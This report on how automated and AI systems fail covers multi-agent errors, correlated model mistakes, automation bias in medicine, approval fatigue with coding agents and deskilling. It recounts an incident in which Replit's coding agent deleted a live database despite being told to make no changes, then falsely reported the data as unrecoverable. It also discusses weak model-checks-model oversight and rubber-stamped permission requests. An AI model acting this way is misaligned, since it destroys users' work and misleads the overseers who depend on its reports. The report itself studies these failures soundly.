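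*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analysed 3,211 failed runs and attributed the failures less to isolated errors at the start than to poor repair, verification and agreement. Problems with the moderating agent or the hierarchy among agents appeared in 43 percent of the runs. Adding agents also caused problems, since groups of seven were unusually likely to get stuck after reaching a state where the answer was unknown. The study covered only failed runs, so its figures do not measure how often systems fail.

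Cemri and colleagues (2025) had earlier reached a compatible result from more than 1,600 recorded runs of seven systems. They found 14 types of failure, which they grouped under faulty system design, poor coordination between agents and inadequate checking of results, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). Clearer roles and better coordination did not solve the problem in a similar study by Pan and colleagues, which *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reviews.

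In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), agents that dealt directly with the outside world, by browsing websites or editing code, accounted for around half of the failures or more, while planning agents accounted for 18 to 29 percent. The study also tested how well an automated analysis could find the step that caused a run to fail. On one system, the analysis found that step 52 percent of the time when it came late in the run, but only 8 percent when it came early, where an error can affect the most later steps.

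Some agents correct the errors they receive. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how individual agents responded to faulty input and used the results to predict how errors would spread through six kinds of workflow. Their predicted ordering of the test conditions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual ordering, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. If this holds outside the laboratory, a developer could find and repair the specific agent that amplifies errors. *AgentAsk* (2025) tested a more general remedy, in which agents ask each other to clarify unclear messages, and improved accuracy by up to 4.69 percent. All of these experiments used benchmark tasks such as answering questions or writing code, so they do not show how often agents would fail in a hospital or a benefits office.

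An incident from July 2025 shows how a chain can fail. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a software business community, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. In messages that Lemkin posted publicly, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results before it ran the command. It then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

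The agent's explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour. The order of events is clearer. The agent misread the situation, ran a destructive command, and then gave a false report. If Lemkin had believed the report, an easily reversed mistake would have become a permanent loss.

### Correlation

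Errors can also coincide in systems that never exchange data. Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 5 percent of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all five reject a given good applicant is 0.05 to the fifth power, or about 3 in 10 million. If all five use the same model, and it always gives the same applicant the same answer, the probability is 5 percent. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so a regulator who examined the lenders one at a time would see no difference. Real lenders fall somewhere in between even without AI, since they tend to consult the same credit records.

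Buying models from different companies does less to prevent shared errors than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and would attract even unrelated models.

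The same group simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a pool of 20, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

A further simulation by Kim and colleagues found benefits as well as harms from shared models. Each firm could hire one person and each applicant could accept one job. When all firms used the same model, applicants who found work got jobs they ranked higher, because the favoured candidates received several offers and could choose. Sending out more applications also gave people less of an advantage. But firms were worst at hiring the best candidates when they all relied on one randomly chosen model. Correlated decisions can therefore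 improve the average match while leaving some people rejected everywhere, which is the greater concern when the service is essential.

Several newer studies also find that models share mistakes:

- On questions about Colombian law, models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. For comparison, 15 independent voters who are each right 75 percent of the time would produce a correct majority about 98 percent of the time.
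- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. Among human forecasters, the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the exact figure may not apply to current models.

Shared mistakes weaken a popular safeguard, in which one model checks another's work. The check fails when both make the same error. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

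*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If one model errs 10 percent of the time and the other 5 percent, independent errors coincide in 0.5 percent of cases. The worst possible result is 5 percent, when the better model makes no mistake that the other does not share. A correlation of 0.36 gives 2.9 percent.

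That correlation is the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between models of the same family using one method of reading the models' internal states. Between models of different families, the correlation fell to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a second method, mixing families made the result slightly worse. The share varied much more between pairs of models, from 0.5 to 29 percent. An organisation that wants a second model as a check should therefore measure how often that particular pair fails together, and cannot rely on the models having different makers.

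More accurate models can make fewer shared errors even as the correlation between their errors rises. If two models each err on 10 percent of cases and share 60 percent of their mistakes, both are wrong on 6 percent of cases. If two better models each err on 2 percent of cases and share every mistake, both are wrong on only 2 percent. Fewer people are harmed in the second case, but none of them would be helped by a second opinion from the other model.

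### Feedback

An automated decision can change the data that people later use to judge or retrain the system. For example, a lender's model might put the risk of default for self-employed cleaners at 20 percent when the true risk is 5 percent. If the lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 10 percent, no cleaner gets a loan or can show that they would have repaid it, so the estimate stays at 20 percent however often the lender retrains the model.

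The opposite mistake, underestimating risk, tends to correct itself. If the model had estimated 2 percent for a group whose true risk was 20 percent, the lender would have made the loans and soon seen the defaults. A feedback loop preserves an error when the decision prevents evidence against it from appearing, as wrongful refusals often do. The pneumonia model's mistake would probably have shown up in the records eventually, but only after more asthmatics had been sent home and died.

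Mistakes can enter official records without any machine learning. Robodebt's software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match employers' names. A later check against the same files would find a discrepancy that the software had created. An agency can also influence a review that is later cited as independent approval of its work. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined Robodebt in 2017 and, with much input from the department's staff, reported that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available. Ministers and officials then cited that report as independent proof that the scheme was lawful.

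Mitchell and colleagues describe how human supervision of AI agents could help errors persist. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. If developers use records of these interactions to train later models, careless approvals can be mistaken for evidence that the agent did well. This feedback loop is plausible, but the paper presents it only as a potential effect. To measure it, developers would need to compare approvals with independent judgments of the same actions.

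### Speed

The faster an automated process runs, the further an error can spread before anyone can react. On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The account that follows comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

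Knight used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. In late July its staff installed new code for a trading programme that would open on August 1. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on the old function, so orders meant for the new code activated the old function on that server.

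The old function had stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the part that kept count and never retested the rest. When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders with no count to stop it. The program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. In 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight made over half of the trades, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

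Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff did not act on them before trading began at 9:30. Staff could then see a huge position building up but could not quickly tell where it came from, and no automatic limit stopped the program.

Their attempted repair made the loss worse. Under time pressure and with full access to the system, they suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked properly. Those servers also still held the old function, and they began to malfunction like the eighth.

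The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. That judgment benefits from hindsight, but the check would have cost very little. Finding the fault during trading was far harder, because every minute of diagnosis added millions of dollars to the loss. Slower processes are not necessarily safer. Almost three years passed between the first public outcry over Robodebt and the end of averaging, and the government spent much of that time defending the scheme.

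### Human error and central correction

Human organisations can also replicate errors without software. A ministry can send a mistaken instruction to every office, and a bank can train all its staff to misread the same document. Robodebt began partly by hand. In 2015 the department ran a manual version, using employers' figures to raise debts when people did not respond. Before the scheme, officers had sometimes averaged income, though only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement.

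Automation allowed errors to occur on a larger scale and removed chances to notice them. When officers reviewed 20,000 files a year, their working hours limited how many mistakes they could make. Because they saw each file, they could also ask an employer about a strange figure. These protections were accidental and had a drawback, since staff who exercise judgment will treat similar people differently. A program that applies a rule consistently can be fairer than a thousand officials who each apply it in their own way, but this depends on the rule being correct and on someone finding out quickly if it is not.

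Defenders of central systems can also point out that one correction helps everybody. If a thousand officials make a thousand different mistakes, no single change can correct them all, and there may be no reliable way to find the people affected. The errors caused by averaging shared a flaw that could be searched for. Once the government conceded, it could stop the practice for everyone and refund about 381,000 people, including many who had never appealed. A manual system with the same number of scattered errors would probably have left more people without refunds.

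But the correction has to be early and right. Refunds in 2020 did not undo years of fear and debt collection, and the government needed a large and costly programme to work out which debts to withdraw. Knight's staff made a central correction within minutes, but it spread the fault. Before rushing a change to a shared system, an organisation needs to know whether it can safely stop it first.

Australia has since faced that choice with another part of its welfare system, the targeted compliance framework, which penalises people who do not meet the conditions attached to their benefits. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the government began suspending some of the most severe automated penalties because of an error-ridden IT system and failures to implement social security policy. Suspension protected everyone subject to those penalties at once,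 which is the promised advantage of central control, but the repair took more than two years. The department confirmed that the penalties would resume in late October 2026, citing software changes and better training. Welfare advocates objected that it had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

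## Over-reliance on automated recommendations

Many organisations rely on a person to catch a system's mistakes before they do harm. For example, a radiologist checks the scan as well as the software's reading, and a caseworker opens the file before stopping a payment. This works only if the person notices the error and is willing to act on it. In experiments and accident investigations, trained people have often failed to do so, even after being warned that the system could be wrong.

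### Automation bias, complacency and calibrated reliance

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when a doctor prescribes a drug that the software recommends but the patient's history rules out. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software did not mark.

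The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes complacency as a drop in performance that occurs when an operator does not monitor an automated system adequately (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). A complacent operator stops looking for evidence, while someone with automation bias may look at the evidence and still follow the system's recommendation. In practice the two overlap, and investigators often cannot tell which one caused a mistake.

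Deferring to a system that is usually right can be sensible. Suppose a program and a doctor each judge whether an X-ray shows a fracture. The program is right 95 percent of the time, the doctor is right 85 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 18.5 percent of the X-rays. The program will be right in 77 percent of those disagreements, so a doctor with no other information should always defer to it.

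Now suppose the program is right on only 60 percent of children's X-rays, while the doctor is still right on 85 percent. When they disagree about a child's X-ray, the doctor will be right 79 percent of the time and should stop deferring to the program. Calibrated reliance means matching trust to the system's accuracy in the case at hand. Over-reliance means following the system more often than that accuracy warrants. To avoid it, the doctor has to know that the program is less accurate on children's X-rays, which an overall accuracy figure would not show.

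A high rate of agreement does not prove over-reliance. Staff who accept 97 percent of a system's recommendations may be careless, or the system may be right that often. To find out, researchers need to know which recommendations were wrong and, ideally, what the same staff would have decided on their own.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Black Box Warning* cites an older medical study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary drug treatment.

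In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
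|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong after a wrong suggestion. These figures probably overstate the danger in an ordinary hospital. The review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) points out that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a product in use. The scale also has several categories, so a wrong rating was not necessarily a missed cancer. Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, the experiment does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without one.

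In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals look for a torn ligament in 200 knee MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan twice, once with a real AI system and once without, at least 14 days apart. The researchers randomly chose who would start with the AI to guard against practice effects.

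With the AI, clinicians' overall accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 percent. In 833 of the 8,000 assisted readings, a clinician who had been wrong alone was right with the AI's correct advice. In 132 readings, a clinician who had been right alone followed the AI's incorrect advice. Those 132 made up 45.5 percent of the 290 errors that clinicians made with the AI, a large share partly because the AI had removed so many other errors.

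The figure may also be somewhat too high, because some of the 132 mistakes could be changes of mind unrelated to the software. People evidently do change their minds between sessions for other reasons, since in 0.8 percent of the assisted readings clinicians went from a wrong answer to the right one against the AI's advice.

To prevent over-reliance, one study showed clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes, displayed its confidence beside each diagnosis and warned them not to trust it when confidence was low. Clinicians were still misled most often when the displayed confidence was only 25 percent, and in that range they did worse with the AI than without it. Warnings alone are therefore weak protection, although the EU AI Act expects human overseers to stay alert to automation bias.

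Wang and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the software had hidden its diagnosis on the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead. Misled readings would have fallen from 132 to 77, and corrected readings only from 833 to 806. They identified the risky scans from the same experiment, so the benefit might be smaller with new patients and clinicians.

### Explanations and confidence

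Developers often add explanations to recommendations so that users can spot bad advice. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this works with 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists. The clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients, five times alone and twelve times with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine learning model. A third of the recommendations were wrong. Five experts had already rated 24 drugs for each patient, giving the best choices 1, fair ones 0.5 and the worst 0.

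Clinicians scored an average of 0.357 when working alone and 0.299 when given a wrong recommendation. When the wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation, which listed four features of the patient's history, they scored 0.262. The accurate details about the patient may have made a bad choice look well considered. With a fuller explanation, based on experts' rules for prescribing, they scored 0.327.

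The experiment suggests that explanations did not protect clinicians from bad advice, but it does not establish that simple explanations are worse than none. Wrong advice without any explanation gave 0.298, which was not significantly different from the 0.262. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a similar result from a study led by Sarah Jabbour, published in December 2023. AI models with a systematic bias lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, and by about nine when the models also showed explanations.

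People are also poor judges of whether a system has misled them. The clinicians choosing antidepressants were about equally confident whether they had good advice, bad advice or none. In a 2026 study, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5 percent of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40 percent when it did not, but their confidence did not vary with the software's accuracy. Wang and colleagues interviewed 20 of their 40 clinicians, and all 20 denied that the AI had misled them. Staff who rely too much on a system will probably say they don't if their employer asks.

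### Problems the system does not flag

In a study published in July 2026, Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and her colleagues examined errors of omission by tracking readers' eyes. Ten people read mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results for 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark. The typical reader found 71 percent of those cancers without AI and 39 percent with it.

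Readers looked slightly less at the cancers the tool had missed, with 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 when they worked alone. This small change may not explain the large drop in detection. Readers may have seen some of the cancers but judged them harmless because the tool had not marked them.

The same readers were better at dismissing false alarms. When the tool had marked something harmless, they correctly cleared 39 percent of the cases, compared with 21 percent without the tool. A mark gives the reader something to examine and reject. Chen and colleagues advise developers to prioritize reducing missed cancers, but without adding many more marks. Readers spent 34 seconds on images with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on images with none.

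This pilot study suggests that when a tool misses a cancer, the patient can be worse off than if the radiologist had never used it. Its figures cannot be used to estimate how many cancers a screening programme would miss, because the researchers chose a set of cases in which the tool was wrong almost half the time.

### Why people follow wrong recommendations

One cause of over-reliance is anchoring, in which a first answer influences later judgments. A radiologist who sees a suggested rating before studying the image may ask whether that rating is reasonable, which is easier than deciding what it should be. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system when they see its decision before forming their own. An organisation could require staff to record their own view first, but this would take up some of the time the software was meant to save.

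Another cause, according to the EDPS, is that operators defer to a system's apparent expertise when it handles specialised data they feel unqualified to question. Consistent with this, the odds of changing an answer because of the AI in the knee experiment, for better or worse, were nearly five times as high for general orthopaedic clinicians as for sports medicine specialists. A 2026 simulation of breast imaging decisions, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that more senior trainees were much less prone to the bias, although it had only 20 participants.

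Scepticism does not guarantee better decisions, however. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for those who were extremely familiar with it. Clinicians more familiar with machine learning were more confident but tended to make worse choices.

Time pressure makes checking harder. A trial registration published by MedPath lists crowded clinics, financial pressure to work quickly and tiredness at the end of long shifts among the conditions that can worsen automation bias. Software can add to the time pressure. In the knee experiment, general orthopaedic clinicians cut their average reading time from 16.1 to 8.9 seconds per scan with the AI's help. A hospital that expects this saving every day will schedule more scans, leaving clinicians less time to question a doubtful one.

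Operators may also hold back from overriding a system, the EDPS notes, because they fear the consequences if it later proves to have been right. If a police officer releases a suspect whom the software rated as high risk and the suspect reoffends, the rating is on file and the officer has to explain why they ignored it. Detaining a suspect who would never have reoffended is safer for the officer, because nobody is likely to find out.

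But making users feel responsible for their own decisions can also reduce automation bias, Dratsch argues in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. The effect of accountability probably depends on what an organisation punishes. If it investigates overrides that go wrong but never wrong recommendations that staff accepted, staff will learn that agreeing is safer.

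### Watching for rare failures

Operators can become less vigilant as a system becomes more reliable. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem, that automation can leave operators poorly prepared for the situations in which they are most needed.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how this can happen. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to hold back emergency braking, partly to avoid braking for false alarms, and relied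 on the operator to prevent a collision.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. According to the NTSB, she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond in time.

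The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system in control. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one and gave the remaining operator both jobs. It filmed the operators but rarely checked the recordings. When it did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, so it had evidence that the problem went beyond one person.

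The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, including its lack of adequate measures against complacency, as a contributing factor, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Marc Green objects to this ranking in *Death By Uber 4*, arguing that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many uneventful trips and that the word "complacency" blames the operator's state of mind.

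Watching a television show is much worse than a lapse of attention, and Uber's rules forbade it. But Green's objection is persuasive as a point about prevention, because punishing one operator does little for the next one, who will face the same monotonous task. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also allowed the car's factory-fitted emergency brakes to work while Uber's system was driving.

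### Advice from language models

Language models present right and wrong answers in the same fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion* says this plausibly makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested the link directly. Recent trials do show that doctors can make mistakes by following a language model's incorrect advice.

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment, according to *Automation Bias in Large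 Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

That average understates the effect of bad advice because it includes three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those cases, their scores on the other three must have differed by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so some physicians may never have seen the errors. The trial shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but it had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much worse bad advice is than no advice.

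*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial of a remedy, using a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases, three of which came with deliberately wrong recommendations. One group also saw the model's overall benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

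The result is encouraging because the traffic light marked which recommendations physicians should examine, whereas a general warning applies equally to all of them. But the researchers had inserted the errors themselves. Language models often make the same mistakes, so the three models that set the traffic light might rate a naturally occurring error as correct. The green light could then make physicians trust the wrong recommendation even more.

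### Approval fatigue

People who supervise AI agents have to judge actions as well as advice. A coding agent may ask dozens of times in an afternoon for permission to run a command, edit a file or install a program. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the resulting inattention "approval fatigue."

Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person supervising an agent for safety is also using it to get work done, so every interruption delays their own project. To judge an agent's request properly, they would also need to follow its plan, its earlier actions and the results from its tools, which appear faster than anyone can read them. Experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

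Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on over-reliance in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

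Fatigue can explain at most part of this result. About 83 percent of the testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, before they had much time to tire. They may have approved it out of habit, not understood it, or not cared because nothing of their own was at risk in the test environment. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the later figure may also reflect differences between the testers who got through 50 requests and those who did not.

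Data from ordinary use are consistent with users approving requests out of habit. Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, though most of those requests are probably safe. They reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval. A plan gives people more to disagree with, but they may also read it more carefully because it comes up less often and concerns something they care about. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

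Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The software developer Simon Willison, an independent commentator on AI tools, nevertheless agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them behave safely. An organisation that uses agents in a critical process cannot treat a log of human approvals as proof that anyone reviewed the actions.

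### Rejecting good advice

People also rely on systems too little. In the antidepressant experiment, a clinician who accepted every recommendation would have scored 0.667, because most were correct. Clinicians who saw the recommendations scored 0.356, almost exactly what they scored without them. Incorrect recommendations lowered their scores, and correct ones did not significantly improve them.

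A trial with a language model found a similar gap. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to a model in addition to their usual reference sources. Those with access scored 76 percent and the others 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have rejected good answers, and others may have asked narrow questions and never seen the diagnosis the model would have given for the whole case.

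Evidence from a working clinic is also more reassuring than the laboratory experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A statistical analysis could barely distinguish the two sets, and the researchers found no sign that physicians had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. But the trial did not test how physicians would respond to a serious chatbot error, and those whose notes look normal may still miss a problem that the chatbot failed to mention.

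The knee experiment offers the best evidence that people can tell good advice from bad. Clinicians who had been wrong alone switched to the right answer about 97 percent of the time when the AI was right, and those who had been right alone resisted the AI's wrong advice about three-quarters of the time. With the AI's help, clinicians were more accurate than either they or the AI had been alone. They could check every recommendation against the scan, which a caseworker with only a risk score cannot do.

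## Loss of human skill

The clinicians in the knee experiment could correct the AI because they had learned to read MRI scans without it. Staff can keep correcting AI errors only while experienced clinicians retain that skill and new ones learn it, and automation can interfere with both.

### Lost skills, missing skills and lapses of attention

Deskilling is the decline of a person's ability through lack of practice after an organisation automates the task. A radiologist who read scans alone for twenty years and then relied on software for five may have lost some of that ability. A colleague who trained with the software from the first day may never have developed it. In a lapse of attention, a person has the skill but does not use it, as with the Uber operator in Tempe, who presumably knew how to brake for a pedestrian but was looking at her phone.

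An employer could tell inattention, lost skill and a lack of training apart by switching the software off, with advance warning and time for staff to do the work. People who had just stopped paying attention should do well at once. People who have lost the skill should recover it with some practice, while people who never learned the task will need full training. A study that only records worse performance without the software cannot show which of these problems caused it.

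### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), drew the examples for her warning about unprepared operators mainly from industrial plants, where people control continuous processes.

The argument is that engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Operators who no longer control the process by hand lose their fine skills, especially in the timing and size of adjustments. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions. After years of monitoring, the same operator may overshoot and have to correct, as a beginner does, and be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own correction.

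Knowledge also fades without use, because people recall most easily what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. An operator who has only been watching also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for this in an emergency.

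The operator has to take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions, so the job demands more skill than usual from someone whose skills have declined. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training. She also warned that the loss of skill would be delayed, because former manual operators were supervising the automated plants of her time. Later generations could not be expected to have their skills.

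The paper is a short argument supported by a few studies of operators, and it does not measure how fast skills decline. It also implies that the danger is greatest where the automation almost always works, since operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancerous, such as adenomas. The most common measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Newer equipment includes AI that marks suspected growths on the screen.

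*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The tool then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

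| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, 39 more than they did. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference.

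Detection with AI was no better than the doctors had managed before it was introduced. A trial that compared only the two later groups in the table would still suggest that AI raised detection from 22.4 to 25.3 percent. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may therefore have overstated the benefit of AI, because their comparison groups included doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

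The study found no decline in the detection of the most dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, and the doctors found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. These numbers are too small to rule out a decline, but the measured loss was mainly in less advanced growths.

Detection also fell unevenly, from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men. The men's decline could be due to chance. On those figures, the five women account for about two-thirds of the drop in detections, but this is hard to interpret because the study was too small to measure individual doctors reliably.

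### Other explanations for the drop

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. To do that, the researchers would have needed a similar group of doctors who did not receive the AI.

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the extra work could have tired the doctors or left them less time for each patient. The study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel, so it cannot test this.

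The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The reason for the examination was unknown in 37 percent of cases. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, raises this concern and adds that the doctors' overall detection rate was low by American standards, so the result may not apply to the United States. Chance could also explain part of the pattern. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7 percent, had the largest fall, as one would expect if its first three months had been unusually good.

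Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly think that regular use of AI may make doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If so, the result is closer to a lapse of attention than to deskilling in the strict sense, though the harm to a patient whose adenoma is missed is the same.

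Two letters to the journal gave different accounts of what the doctors might have been doing. Levartovsky and Kopylov cited an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less when AI was on, and inferred that users wait for its marks and stop searching systematically. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called the change "skill reallocation", meaning that a doctor who trusts the AI to spot growths might spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They considered this shift harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills its staff need when the AI is absent or wrong.

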